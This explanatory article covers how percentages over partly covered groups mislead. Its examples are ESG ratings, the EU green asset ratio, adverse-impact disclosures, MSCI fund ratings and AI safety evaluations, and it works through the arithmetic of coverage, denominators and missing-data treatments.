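# Denominators and coverage reporting in third-party ratings and AI safety evaluations

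## What a percentage over a covered subset tells the reader

Organisations that rate companies or test AI systems often publish their findings as percentages, such as the share of a fund's holdings with a climate target or the share of AI developers that meet a safety standard. The publisher can only count the entities it has results for, but readers tend to think the percentage describes the whole group, including entities without a result.

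In a hypothetical example, 20 companies develop advanced AI systems, and an evaluator examines the safety practices of 8 of them. Six pass, so "75% of evaluated developers pass" is true. If a headline drops the word "evaluated", as easily happens, the sentence becomes a claim about all 20 companies, most of which nobody has examined. Of the 20, 6 are known to pass (30%), 2 are known to fail (10%), and 12 have no result (60%). The 30% is the share known to pass, not an estimate of the share that would pass if all 20 were examined. "Only 30% of AI developers pass" would be as unfounded as the 75% claim, because it counts the 12 unexamined companies as failures.

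Four terms help distinguish these figures. The *universe* is all the entities that the reader will take a statement to be about, here the 20 developers. The *covered subset* is the part of the universe for which a rating, measurement or evaluation result exists, here the 8. The *denominator* is the number or weight under the fraction line, here 8 for the 75% and 20 for the 30%. *Coverage* is the covered subset as a share of the universe, here 8/20, or 40%. Because the universe depends on what the reader understands, a publisher who writes "AI developers" in a title has made AI developers the universe, regardless of what the methods appendix says about the 8.

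### Who produces these figures and who reads them

Much of the practical experience with partial coverage comes from environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, which are opinions or scores on how a company or other issuer of securities handles ESG matters or how exposed it is to ESG risks. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) limits the term to opinions and scores based on both an established methodology and a defined ranking system, such as rating categories. This excludes plain data on emissions or controversies, though investors rely on those too. The rules have applied since 2 July 2026, with the European Securities and Markets Authority as direct supervisor, according to its *ESG Rating Providers* page.

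*Environmental, Social and Governance (ESG) Ratings and Data Products Providers* (2021), a market survey by the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), cites an estimate of 160 providers worldwide, a few with global reach and many regional or specialised. Their main customers are investors, and where providers gave figures, subscribers accounted for 85% to 100% of revenue. IOSCO warns that because subscribers want broad coverage, providers may feel pressure to deliver it even where the underlying data are too thin. High coverage is therefore not in itself a good sign, since some of the covered results may be estimates. *The evolving landscape of ESG ratings and data products* (2026), from the International Capital Market Association (ICMA), lists the use of estimates and proxies among the ways these products differ. The 19 user organisations that responded to IOSCO generally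 did not formally verify the ratings and data they bought.

Asset managers also combine data on individual holdings into fund-level figures, such as a fund's carbon footprint. In Europe, they send these figures to distributors and financial advisers in a standard file, the European ESG Template. Advisers use the figures to match funds to clients.

AI safety evaluations are a looser category that includes both direct tests of a system, such as measuring how often it helps with a dangerous request, and assessments of a developer's policies, internal controls and publications. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, gives developers letter grades. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities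 grow* (2026). Axios also wrote that existential safety, which covers catastrophes such as loss of control over AI, was the weakest category "across the industry". The grades support that claim only for the nine companies, none of which got better than a D+ in that category. The institute itself refers to "leading AI companies", a smaller group than the industry.

First-party results come from the system's own developer, and third-party results come from anyone else. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) examined both kinds of results on the social impacts of AI models. Of the 248 sources it examined that were published after a model's release, 211 were fully third-party and 17 were fully first-party. In the remaining 20, a model provider reported on its own model and on other providers' models.

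*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores developers' safety policies, describes one under which the developer shares results with government bodies, internal staff, the board and a separate oversight trust, and publishes a summary. The policy does not require third parties to replicate the results. Members of the public who see only the summary cannot work out the denominator unless the summary includes it.

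### Coverage by count and by weight

Coverage by count gives every entity equal weight. In July 2022, shortly after asset managers began submitting the European template voluntarily, Morningstar had collected template data on 70,580 share classes (the variants in which a fund is sold). According to Morningstar's *The European ESG Template EET Ahead of MiFID II Amendment*, that was 43% of all share classes within the scope of the EU's investment rules. A share class with a handful of investors counts as much toward that 43% as one holding billions of euros, so the figure doesn't measure how much of investors' money was in share classes with data.

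Coverage by weight answers that second kind of question. It adds up the value, revenue, users or whatever else matters for the covered entities and divides by the total for the universe. A guide by the asset manager M&G (2025) has a small model fund of €354 million:

| Holding | Value | Carbon footprint |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 | €200m | 120 |
| Company 2 | €100m | No data |
| Government bonds | €50m | Not applicable |
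| Cash | €4m | Not applicable |

One of the two companies has data, so coverage of companies by count is 50%. By value it is 200/300, or 67%, which is the coverage M&G reports. As a share of the whole fund it would be 200/354, or 56%. All three are correct, but a reader who sees only "coverage: 67%" can't tell which one it is.

The gap can be much wider. If the 8 evaluated developers in the invented example served 90% of all users of advanced AI, coverage would be 40% by count and 90% by users. An evaluator could not put the 90% next to the 75% pass rate, though, because coverage and result need the same weights, and the 75% counts each developer equally. Weighted by users, the pass rate might be 95% or 20%, depending on which two developers failed.

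### The part of the universe that the result leaves out

A short identity connects the figure for the covered subset with the figure for the universe:

p = c × p_covered + (1 − c) × p_uncovered

Here p is the share of the universe that would pass if someone evaluated every member, and c is coverage, written as a fraction. The percentage evaluators normally publish is p_covered, the share of the covered subset that passes. The uncovered fraction is 1 − c, and p_uncovered is the share of it that would pass. If the percentage is weighted, c and both shares take the same weights. The identity also holds for averages, such as a mean score.

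With the numbers of the example:

p = 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × p_uncovered = 0.30 + 0.6 × p_uncovered

If the evaluator has counted the universe of developers, the evaluation supplies the 0.30 and the 0.6, but not p_uncovered, the pass rate among the 12 developers it did not examine. If 3 of those 12 would pass, the share for all 20 is 45%. The share is 75% only if exactly 9 of the 12 would pass, the same rate as among the 8 examined. Anyone who reads "75%" as a statement about AI developers in general is assuming that the two rates are equal, usually without noticing.

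The identity is the law of total probability, which econometricians have used for decades on surveys with missing answers. Molinari's *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) gives an example from the economist Charles Manski in which a researcher wants to know how likely a homeless person is to have a home six months later, but cannot locate everyone again. She can calculate p_covered from the people she finds, but she has no data on whether the others have homes. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, writes out the same decomposition and concludes that data collection "reveals nothing about" the missing outcomes. However, p_uncovered must lie between 0 and 1, which limits the possible values of p for the whole population.

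Manski distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, which persist however large the sample gets. An evaluator who repeatedly examined the same 8 developers could estimate p_covered more precisely but would still know nothing more about p_uncovered. Evaluating a ninth developer does help, because it moves one company out of the uncovered group.

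Statisticians say outcomes are "missing at random" when the missing ones do not differ systematically from the observed ones. Manski thinks this assumption is rarely credible for data from passive observation, but makes an exception for ideal randomised experiments. Similarly, if the evaluator had drawn the 8 companies by lot from the 20, and all 8 had taken part, they would be a random sample, and ordinary sampling error would describe the uncertainty, which would be large with 8 companies. But evaluators seldom choose companies by lot, and entities with results tend to differ from those without.

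The identity also applies to an average, as in the model fund. Taking the two companies as the universe, the carbon footprint is 0.67 × 120 + 0.33 × the footprint of Company 2, or about 80 plus an unknown amount. M&G's guide gives two ways to report the fund over these assets, with results of 80 and 120, neither of which includes any measurement of Company 2. The 80 is Company 1's contribution alone, and the 120 is Company 1's own footprint used for both companies.

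### Why a result is missing

A blank in a results table can mean that the rater did not look, the entity did not disclose or submit anything, or the measure does not apply. Tables often use the same dash for all three.

Many companies lack a rating simply because the rater never examined them. IOSCO found that ESG ratings cover listed companies more than private ones, large companies more than small ones, and developed financial markets more than emerging ones, and that they also favour the provider's home market. An unrated private company still has emissions and a board. Likewise, the 12 unexamined AI developers have safety practices, good or bad, even if the evaluator left them out only because its budget ran out after 8.

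In other cases the rater asked and got no answer. The Future of Life Institute sent a survey to the nine companies in its index. Five completed it, and Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond. The reviewers could still grade all nine because they worked largely from public policies, research and company disclosures. The index therefore covers all nine companies for grades but only 5/9, or 56%, for survey answers. The 56% should accompany a claim such as "most companies told the institute that they do this", but a claim about the grades doesn't need it. ESG raters also face unanswered questions, and IOSCO reports that some fill the gap with an industry average while others mark the company down.

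M&G's guide marks the cash and government holdings in its model fund "N/A" and keeps "No Data" for Company 2. The carbon footprint divides an issuer's greenhouse gas emissions by its enterprise value, roughly what the whole business is worth, and neither cash nor a government has an enterprise value. The European template also separates these cases, using two fields. In the documentation by FundsXML, a data standard for funds, one field holds the percentage of assets that provide data or for which it could be estimated, and the other holds the percentage that could provide data. For the model fund, these are 56% and 85% of total assets. Dividing the first by the second gives the 67%.

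A report should leave an entity out of the denominator without comment only if the measure doesn't apply to it. Cash, for example, has no carbon footprint, so excluding it doesn't change a statement about the companies a fund holds. But a developer that wasn't examined and a company that didn't disclose both have a true value, which counts toward p_uncovered. Excluding them amounts to assuming that p_uncovered equals p_covered, and the report should tell the reader so.

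This holds only if the statement is about companies. BAI (2023), a German association for alternative investments, reported that its members kept asking whether to divide by covered assets, eligible assets, or total assets including cash. It argued for the total, to stay consistent with rules that refer to "all investments". That is reasonable if the reader takes the figure to describe the whole fund, because the denominator must then include cash.

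Evaluators may also be tempted to label missing results "not applicable." A workable test is whether measuring the entity would produce a result. A programming benchmark does not apply to a model that only generates images, but if a model writes code and its developer has kept the score private, the result is missing.

Recording why each result is missing helps readers estimate the true figure. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) estimates how common HIV was in a study population in Malawi where some test results were missing. Some were missing because of careless data collection and others because people had moved away, and the analysis treats both causes as unrelated to HIV status. This is easy to accept for carelessness, but people can move for reasons connected with their health. The more missing results can be treated as unrelated to HIV status, the narrower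 the range in which the true figure can lie. The same reasoning applies to the 12 developers that weren't evaluated. If the evaluator picked its 8 at random and never approached the rest, the 12 probably resemble them. If all 12 refused, there is much less reason to think so, yet the published figures would still be 75% passing and 40% covered.

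## Choosing what to divide by, and what happens when it changes

An evaluator can avoid much of this trouble by settling the denominator before any results come in. This means naming the universe, choosing the unit to count, deciding what to exclude, and applying each exclusion to both the numerator and the denominator, in that order.

The evaluator defines the universe with a rule that a second person could use to produce the same list. "AI developers" is too vague. "Companies that released a general-purpose AI model in the year to June" is better, though "general-purpose" still needs a definition. In the example of the 20 developers, the evaluator could state 40% coverage only because it had such a list.

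The same findings can produce different percentages depending on the unit counted. Suppose seven developers have one model each and all seven models pass a test, while an eighth developer has 13 models that all fail. Then 88% of developers pass, but only 35% of models do. A regulator deciding which companies to inspect would want the developer figure, and a customer comparing the models on sale would want the model figure.

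Exclusions should be decided before the results are known, because it is easy to find a reason to drop a known failure. The European Commission's *Commission Notice on the interpretation and implementation of certain legal provisions* (2026), a set of answers about the EU's green reporting rules, gives an example. A construction company does the same kind of building work in six countries. The work brings in 40% of its turnover, and projects worth 33.3% of turnover meet the green criteria, so 83.3% of the work is green. The failing projects, worth the other 6.7%, are all in one country. Companies may skip assessing activities that together bring in less than 10% of turnover. If this company used that allowance for the failing country, it could report that 100% of the work it assessed was green.

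The Commission tells companies not to split an activity in this way. A company may leave out everything it does in a small market, but only if, among other conditions, its financial accounts don't already show that business as a separate segment. The accounts serve another purpose, so the company has less freedom to redraw segments to suit a green percentage. An AI evaluator could get similar protection by publishing dated exclusion rules before running any tests.

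Everything in the numerator of a share must also be in the denominator, and each item in the denominator must have been able to count in the numerator. If a company cannot count as a pass whatever it does, keeping it in the denominator lowers the percentage for a reason unrelated to its conduct.

### The green asset ratio

For several years European banks published a ratio that broke this last rule. It rests on the EU Taxonomy, a classification of economic activities with technical criteria for calling them environmentally sustainable. An activity is *eligible* if the Taxonomy has criteria for it, and *aligned* if it meets them. The green asset ratio is the aligned share of a bank's covered assets:

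green asset ratio = Taxonomy-aligned assets / covered assets

When a bank makes a general-purpose loan to a company, it doesn't know what the money will pay for, so it uses the green share that the company reports. A €10 million loan to a company with 20% aligned turnover adds €2 million to the numerator and €10 million to the denominator. The calculation relies on companies' published figures, which EU law requires from only some companies, mainly large ones.

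Under the original method, loans to companies outside the reporting rules counted in the denominator but could not count in the numerator, however green the borrower was. The word "covered" can therefore mislead, because in the regulation it means that an asset is in the denominator, and many such assets had no green figure.

An invented bank shows the size of the effect:

| Assets | € billion | Aligned, € billion |
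|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 40 | 5 |
| Loans to companies inside the reporting rules | 20 | 2 |
| Loans to companies outside the reporting rules | 30 | Could not count |
| Cash, derivatives and similar | 10 | Could not count |

With all €100 billion in the denominator, the ratio is 7%. If the bank removes the last two rows, the ratio rises to 7/60, or 11.7%, even though the bank has made no new green loans.

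Neither figure describes the whole universe, just as the 30% and the 75% in the developer example did not. The green share of the bank's €90 billion of lending depends on how much of the €30 billion lent to non-reporting companies is green. The share would be 10/90, or 11.1%, if €3 billion of that were green, and 7.8% if none were.

### What the EU removed from the ratio

In July 2025 the European Commission adopted the Omnibus delegated act, part of a wider effort to simplify sustainability reporting. The Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) lists the assets that banks must now leave out of both the numerator and the denominator. These include exposures (loans, bonds or shareholdings) to companies with no duty to publish sustainability information, assets held for trading, on-demand interbank loans, derivatives, cash and goodwill.

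An earlier draft would have replaced one asymmetry with another. In its response, the European Banking Federation (2025), a lobby group for banks, pointed out that the draft removed companies outside the reporting rules from the denominator only. Read literally, the draft would have let the invented bank count €3 billion of green loans to such companies in the numerator while dropping all €30 billion from the denominator. With cash and derivatives still in the denominator, that gives 10/70, or 14.3%, which is higher than the bank's green share under any sensible choice of denominator. The federation asked that anything excluded from either the numerator or the denominator also be excluded from the other.

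The final act has that symmetry for companies, but the denominator now depends on the scope of another law. In February 2026 the EU limited mandatory sustainability reporting to companies with at least 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. The Commission estimates that only about 10,000 companies will have to report, according to *Draft Implementing Technical Standards amending Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/3172* (2026) from the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical rules for EU banks. The original method would have left even more loans in the denominator that could not count in the numerator. The new method excludes those loans from both, so the ratio describes a smaller part of the bank.

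Even with symmetry, a bank can raise the figure without making its lending greener. Suppose the invented bank moves €5 billion of non-green lending from reporting companies to smaller ones that don't report. Its ratio rises from 7/60 (11.7%) to 7/55 (12.7%).

Banks can also choose whether to include some loans. If a bank finances a wind farm through a separate legal entity, and the operator is outside the reporting rules, the European Commission allows the bank to add that loan to the ratio. A bank that assessed all such projects and then added only the green ones would be doing the same thing as the construction company. A bank could prevent this by committing to include either all projects of a given type or none.

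### What ING's study attributes to the method

For the 2025 financial year, banks could choose between the original rules and the new ones, which created something close to an experiment. In *European Taxonomy disclosures 2025*, analysts at the Dutch bank ING collected the ratios of 50 banks from 13 countries. The average ratio, based on companies' turnover, was about 7%, three percentage points higher than the year before. A reader could easily take the increase as evidence of greener lending.

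Of the 50 banks, 28 had switched to the new method. Their ratios rose by nearly four points on average, while those of the 22 banks that kept the original method rose by 0.43 points. If the switchers would otherwise have risen by the same 0.43, the new method added about 3.5 points to the average switcher's ratio. Spread over all 50 banks, that is about 2 points:

28/50 × (4 − 0.43) ≈ 2.0

The two groups together imply an average rise of (28 × 4 + 22 × 0.43)/50, or about 2.4 points, so the method accounts for roughly four fifths of it. ING's headline gives a rise of three points, which would require the switchers to have gained about five. Rounding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since ING puts the 2024 average just under 4% and the 2025 average just above 7%. The two averages may come from slightly different sets of banks, but ING doesn't explain the difference. Either way, its conclusion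 that most of the increase came from the calculation still holds.

The estimate is also weaker because banks chose their own method. Banks with many loans to small companies had the most to gain from switching, so the banks that didn't switch would probably have gained less than 3.5 points. For the banks that did switch, the estimate assumes only that their underlying lending was changing at about the same pace as other banks'. National differences make that uncertain, because every Dutch bank in the sample switched and no Belgian or Portuguese bank did.

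Dutch banks also raise the average. Their ratios rose by about 13 points, which ING attributes to a mix of mortgages and loans to smaller companies. Once loans to smaller companies were removed from the denominator, mortgages made up a larger share of it, and ING notes that the Dutch scale for the energy performance of buildings is less strict than most. ING does not say how many Dutch banks are in the sample. If there were four, the other 24 switchers would have gained only about 2.5 points on average.

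The new rules also included the 10% allowance for small activities, so the 3.5 points reflect the combined effect of the rules, not just the change in denominator. ING's figures on eligible assets help separate the two effects. Across a sample of 40 banks, the value of eligible assets grew by less than 5%, while the average eligible share of covered assets in the full sample rose from 37% to 55%. If a single bank had those figures, its denominator would have shrunk by about 29%.

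Comparing each bank's 2025 ratio under both methods would have been better than any of these calculations, because it shows the exact effect of the change without a comparison group. Only three of the 28 switchers published both figures, though others may well have had them. AFME, a trade association for large banks, complains in its *Substantive review of banks' Taxonomy reporting* (2026) that some banks had to run both calculations in parallel because the act appeared in the Official Journal on 8 January 2026, a week after it began to apply.

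### The banks' case and the current law

The banks were right about the original asymmetry, because a ratio that penalises a bank for lending to small companies, whatever those companies do, is a poor guide to how green its lending is. AFME wants to go further and divide aligned assets by eligible assets only, arguing that nobody can measure the sustainability of an activity for which the Taxonomy has no criteria. With ING's averages, that would raise the ratio from 7% to roughly 13% (7/55).

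AFME's version would be narrower, measuring how much of the lending that could meet the criteria actually does. A bank with a tiny eligible portfolio, all of it green, would score 100%. The bank could report that score honestly by publishing the eligible share of its total assets next to it, but readers would be misled if they took the score to describe the whole bank.

The European Banking Federation, an industry group, also warned in March 2025 that successive versions of the ratio would make it hard to compare banks with one another, or one bank with its own past. It still asked that banks be allowed to keep the existing method until the final revision if the EU would not suspend the ratio, and conceded that this would make comparison even harder. The Commission let banks choose a method, but only for 2025. A bank that kept the original rules had to apply them in full, and every bank was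 supposed to state which set it had used.

The ratio remains part of EU law on annual reports. The delegated act entered into force on 28 January 2026 and applies from 1 January, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *Omnibus update EU Taxonomy Delegated Act enters into force*. Until the end of 2027, however, a bank may omit the detailed Taxonomy figures if it states that it claims no Taxonomy-aligned activities. The European Commission describes this opt-out as all-or-nothing, so a bank can't use it and still publish its favourable ratios. All 50 banks in ING's sample published their figures for 2025 anyway.

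Banks also had to publish the ratio in their Pillar 3 reports, a separate set of risk disclosures for investors and other market participants, but it is disappearing from them. In August 2025 the EBA advised national supervisors not to prioritise enforcement of the relevant templates. Only three of 30 large banks then gave the ratio for the second quarter, according to Risk.net's *Thrown under the Omnibus*. This doesn't contradict ING's figure of 50 out of 50, because ING looked at annual reports.

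On 22 June 2026 the EBA (2026) published final draft standards that drop Taxonomy disclosures from Pillar 3, partly because they duplicate the annual report. ESG Today's *EBA Simplifies ESG Reporting for Banks* reported another reason, which is that a significant proportion of banks' borrowers and other counterparties now fall outside the ratio's scope. The EBA expects the standards to apply to disclosures as of 31 December 2026, or a year later for small banks, but the Commission must adopt them first. In August 2026 the EBA's page for the *Draft Implementing Technical Standards on amended disclosure requirements for ESG risks* still listed them as "Not yet applicable".

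The Commission is reviewing the Taxonomy disclosure rules again, and AFME expects revised requirements to enter into force in the third quarter of 2027. Anyone building a time series of green asset ratios should therefore record the method next to each value.

### How one report can contain both 4% and 89%

Two denominators in the same document can give very different impressions, even when no method has changed. The three European Supervisory Authorities, which oversee banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets in the EU, report every year on how investment firms disclose "principal adverse impacts", the most significant negative effects of investments on people and the environment. Their 2025 report, *Principal Adverse Impact disclosures under the Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation*, contains two sets of figures for investment products. "Article 8" products promote environmental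 or social characteristics, and "Article 9" products have sustainable investment as their objective.

| | National supervisors' data | Fund data |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | Products reported by some national supervisors | Funds in an industry data file |
| Unit | Product, including managed portfolios | Fund |
| Verb | Disclose adverse impacts | Consider adverse impacts |
| Article 8 | 1,044 of 24,587 (4.2%) | 10,214 of 11,454 (89.2%) |
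| Article 9 | 58 of 290 (20%) | 943 of 970 (97.2%) |

The two datasets cover only partly overlapping sets of products. The national supervisors' data came from a survey that didn't specify how much of the market each supervisor should cover, and some supervisors could not supply current numbers. The gaps are visible in the Article 9 row, where the supervisors counted 290 products but the fund data contain 970 funds. A full count of all products would have found at least 970. The 24,587 figure is therefore not the total number of Article 8 products in the EU.

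The choice of unit explains much of the 4.2%. The supervisors' data included, for the first time, an exceptionally large number of portfolios from a single investment firm. Each portfolio counts as one product, so that firm's disclosure decisions may dominate the percentage. The report does not give the firm's portfolio count. If it were 20,000 and none of those portfolios disclosed adverse impacts, the rate among all other products would be 1,044/4,587, or about 23%.

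According to the same report, the overall trend is that most products with sustainability characteristics or objectives disclose adverse-impact indicators, which is hard to reconcile with the 4.2% figure. For most of the remaining Article 8 products to disclose, the one firm would need to account for about 22,500 of the 24,587 portfolios and products, and none of the firm's own could disclose. The remark may instead be based on supervisors' general impressions. Either way, a count weighted by assets, or one that showed the firm separately, would have been more informative.

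Considering adverse impacts also differs from disclosing them. A fund "considers" them when its manager says so in the industry file. According to ESMA's *The ESAs note greater effort from financial market participants*, considering them means that the firm should seek to reduce the negative impact of the companies it invests in. Disclosing them requires the firm to publish something. The difference shows in the fund data, which include a figure for total greenhouse gas emissions for 7,071 Article 8 funds, about 62% of the 11,454, and even those figures often cover only part of a fund's holdings.

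An accurate sentence would keep all three elements, as in "Of the 11,454 Article 8 funds in the industry file, 89% declare that they consider adverse impacts." Shortening this to "89% of sustainable funds report their adverse impacts" would get both the group of funds and the verb wrong. The 4.2% figure needs equally careful wording and a note about the single firm.

### Comparing results after the denominator has changed

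Sometimes a publisher has good reason to change a denominator, as the Commission did with the green asset ratio. The publisher should then give both versions for at least one period. Suppose the invented bank had €6.5 billion of aligned assets in 2024 and €7 billion in 2025, with everything else unchanged:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 6.5% | 7.0% |
| New method | 10.8% | 11.7% |

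With the 7.0%, readers can see that greener lending contributed 0.5 points of the rise from 6.5% to 11.7% and the change of method contributed the other 4.7. Without it, they would see only a 5.2-point rise. The exact split depends on which method is used to measure the growth, because the same €0.5 billion equals 0.8 points over the smaller denominator, but the change of method accounts for most of the rise either way.

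Under the European Commission's notice, a bank that switched methods prints the 6.5% and the 11.7% side by side in its template. It should explain in the accompanying text that the methods differ, but adding the recalculated 10.8% is optional. Without that figure, readers know that the two percentages aren't comparable but not how far apart they would be on the same basis.

Undisclosed restatements are worse. The European Supervisory Authorities compared investment firms' statements from successive years and found that some figures for 2022 differed between the statements published in 2023 and 2024. Only a few firms explained or acknowledged the difference. In some cases the older statement was also no longer on the firm's website, so readers had no way to notice a change.

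If the old calculation is no longer possible, a publisher can compare only the entities present in both periods. Suppose the evaluator of AI developers examines the same 8 companies in the second year and adds 4 new ones, and the overall pass rate falls from 75% (6 of 8) to 67% (8 of 12). If 7 of the original 8 pass in the second year, their rate has risen to 88%, and the overall rate fell because only one of the four new companies passed. A headline saying that safety practices are getting worse would then be misleading.

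A comparison has to match items at the level where the denominator changed. Comparing the same 50 banks in both years would not have made the green asset ratio comparable, because the set of loans each bank counted had changed. Each bank would have to compare the two years using only loans to borrowers that both methods include.

A matched comparison also leaves out any entity that joined or left. If two of eight developers fail in the first year and refuse to take part in the second, while the other six pass in both, the matched rate is 100% in both years and doesn't reflect the two refusals. The publisher should name the entities that joined or left and give their last known results. Where neither method is possible, it is better to mark a break in the series and print no year-on-year change.

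## Computing a result when some entities have no data

After choosing the denominator, the publisher must decide how to treat the entities in it that have no data. In a hypothetical share portfolio, companies making up 40% of the value have published their carbon intensity, and their weighted average is 200 tonnes of greenhouse gases emitted per €1 million of sales. The companies making up the other 60% have not published theirs.

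| What the publisher does | Value assumed for the missing 60% | Portfolio result |
|---|---|---|
| Renormalises | 200 | 200 |
| Fills the gaps with zeros | 0 | 80 |
| Imputes from similar companies | 350 | 290 |
| Enters a penalty value | 600 | 440 |
| Withholds the result | None | None |

Each result is 0.4 × 200 plus 0.6 × the assumed value. Skipping blank cells in a spreadsheet, or reading them as zeros, sets the assumed value even if nobody intended it.

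### Renormalising and zero-filling

*Renormalising* means dropping the companies without data and scaling the remaining weights up to 100%. A company that makes up 10% of the invented portfolio then makes up 25% of the calculation. If the missing companies' average differs from that of the others, the error is:

error = (1 − c) × (covered average − uncovered average)

Here c is coverage, as before. If the missing companies really average 350 tonnes, the error is 0.6 × (200 − 350), so the published figure of 200 is 90 tonnes too low.

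*Zero-filling* means entering 0 for every company without data. For carbon intensity, this is almost certainly wrong, because practically every company causes some emissions. The zero-filled result of 80 is the covered companies' contribution to the portfolio's figure, and it depends heavily on how many companies have reported. If companies worth another 20% of the portfolio publish figures that also average 200, the zero-filled result rises to 120 even though no company has emitted more, while the renormalised result stays at 200.

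Replacing missing data with zero also helps or hurts a company's result, depending on the measure. A zero for pollution makes the company look clean, while a zero for the share of women directors makes its board look all-male.

Sometimes zero is the true value. A government bond earns no revenue from gambling, for example, so a publisher can enter 0 for it. The same goes for a company that a researcher has checked and found to have no gambling business. The publisher should record these zeros separately from blanks, because anyone who later renormalises should drop only the blanks.

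### Counting silence as failure

On a pass-or-fail measure, a publisher can count every entity without data as a failure. Of the 20 AI developers, 6 are known to pass, so the result is 30%. The arithmetic is the same as zero-filling, but there is a good case for it when the standard requires disclosure. If developers must publish a safety policy, and the evaluator has searched for one and found nothing, the developer has failed and no data are missing. If the standard concerns internal testing, a developer that discloses nothing may still meet it. Counting missing data as failure also requires the evaluator to have looked or asked, which it hasn't done for companies it left out for lack of budget.

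Scoring a missing answer as a failure gives companies a reason to respond, since they can't do better by withholding a bad result. But it also gives a small company without the staff to fill in questionnaires the same mark as one that is withholding a bad result. If a rater instead fills gaps with the industry average, as IOSCO found some do, a below-average company gains by not answering. AI evaluators make a similar choice when they decide how to score a model's refusal to answer a test item.

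Zero-filling has the opposite effect on a measure of bad conduct, because it counts companies with no data as passing. The EU's adverse-impact indicators include the share of investments in companies that lack processes for monitoring compliance with international standards on responsible business. Suppose a fund has data on 77% of its holdings by value, and companies worth 21% of the fund are known to lack such processes. Zero-filling gives 21%, renormalising gives 27%, and counting companies with no data as failing gives 44%.

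### How MSCI rates a fund

Published ratings often combine several of these treatments. MSCI's *Fund ESG Ratings, Fund ITR, Fund LCT and Fund Energy Transition Methodology* (2026) explains how MSCI, which sells investment indexes and ESG ratings, grades funds from CCC (worst) to AAA (best). MSCI scores each company or government behind a fund's holdings from 0 to 10 on how well it manages ESG risks, and the fund's grade depends on these scores.

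The calculation starts with the weights that the fund discloses. MSCI removes short positions, which are bets that a security will fall in price, and rescales the rest to 100%. It then removes every holding without a score, makes no estimates for them, and rescales again. The fund's score is the average of the remaining scores at these final weights. The July 2026 edition works through an example:

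| Holding | Score | Disclosed weight | Weight without shorts | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company 1, shares | 5.8 | 36.4% | 26.7% | 33.3% |
| Company 2, short position | 8.5 | −36.4% | Removed | Removed |
| Company 3, bond | 2.2 | 36.4% | 26.7% | 33.3% |
| Company 4, shares | Not rated | 18.2% | 13.3% | Removed |
| Government bond | 5.0 | 36.4% | 26.7% | 33.3% |
| Cash | Not rated | 9.1% | 6.7% | Removed |

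The score is (5.8 + 2.2 + 5.0)/3, or 4.33. MSCI divides the 0–10 scale into seven equal bands, one per letter grade, and 4.33 falls just inside BBB, which starts at 4.286. Removing the cash is harmless, but removing Company 4 assumes that it would score the same as the average of the others. The fund's grade depends on that assumption, because a score below 4.0 for Company 4 would lower the grade to BB.

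MSCI calculates two coverage figures for the same fund. "Fund ESG Coverage", which decides whether the fund qualifies for the standard set of rated funds, leaves out cash and counts short positions as uncovered. It is 66.6% for this fund. "Fund ESG Coverage Overall" leaves out short positions and keeps cash, which gives 80%. A third of the remaining 20% is cash, so someone who sees only the 80% might overestimate how much of the fund is unknown.

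MSCI also publishes many other figures about funds, and the treatment of missing data varies among them. In an earlier edition of the methodology, from July 2023, MSCI (2023) set out three ways to combine holdings:

| Method | Typical use | Holdings without data | Result in MSCI's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Shares of revenue | Count as 0 | 11.7% of revenue from gambling |
| Normalised weighted average | Other measures, such as carbon intensity | Removed, with weights rescaled | Carbon intensity of 300 |
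| Percentage sum | Yes-or-no measures, such as ties to tobacco | Add nothing to the total | 26.7% of the fund tied to tobacco |

MSCI normalised carbon intensity because low coverage would otherwise make the figure misleadingly low. Zero-filling would have given 160 instead of 300. But the same problem can affect gambling revenue. In that example, two companies with data each make up 16.7% of the fund and earn 20% and 50% of their revenue from gambling. A third company, at 41.7% of the fund, has no data and counts as 0. If it resembled the other two, the fund's figure would be about 26%. Renormalising would give 35%, which is too high because it also drops the cash and a government bond, whose true values are zero.

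Zero can still be a sensible default for gambling, since most companies have no gambling business. Whether it suits a particular fund depends on what the companies without data do. A casino company without data, for example, should not get a zero.

MSCI states that the tobacco percentage is a minimum. The company without data makes up 13.3% of the fund, so if it also had ties to tobacco, the figure would rise from 26.7% to 40%. A fund factsheet should therefore say "at least 26.7%". The 2026 edition still adds up the percentages for tobacco in an example of a fund that holds another fund, and still includes cash in the total when measuring exposure to things like tobacco or fossil fuels.

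### What a coverage threshold does

The other option is to publish nothing when coverage is too low. The July 2026 edition keeps the thresholds MSCI has used since 2023. At least 65% of a fund's weight must come from securities with an ESG rating, or 50% for bond and money-market funds. The fund also needs at least 10 securities and holdings data no more than a year old, and it can't be a commodity fund. A fund that falls below the coverage threshold can stay in the standard set for up to three months, as long as its coverage is at least 60%, or 45% for bond and money-market funds. This stops funds near the threshold from dropping out and returning every month.

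A threshold protects readers from results based on a small part of a portfolio, where one unusual company can determine the average. But the missing holdings may still differ from the covered ones. Suppose a fund just meets the 65% threshold, its covered holdings average 6.0, and the rest would average 4.0 if rated. MSCI would publish 6.0, an A, but the average for all the holdings would be 5.3, a BBB.

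MSCI also rates funds that fall below the thresholds. Any fund with coverage above 0% gets a letter grade if its holdings data are recent enough and it isn't a commodity fund. But MSCI gives funds below the thresholds no percentile rank, issues no reports on them and leaves them out when it ranks other funds. Clients who use the grades directly therefore need to check the coverage themselves.

Even funds in the standard set can have other ratings based on very little data. MSCI's implied temperature rise band, which classifies funds by how well they align with the Paris climate goals, requires only coverage above 0%. The 65% test applies to ESG rating coverage, so a fund could pass it and still get a temperature band based on 5% of its holdings.

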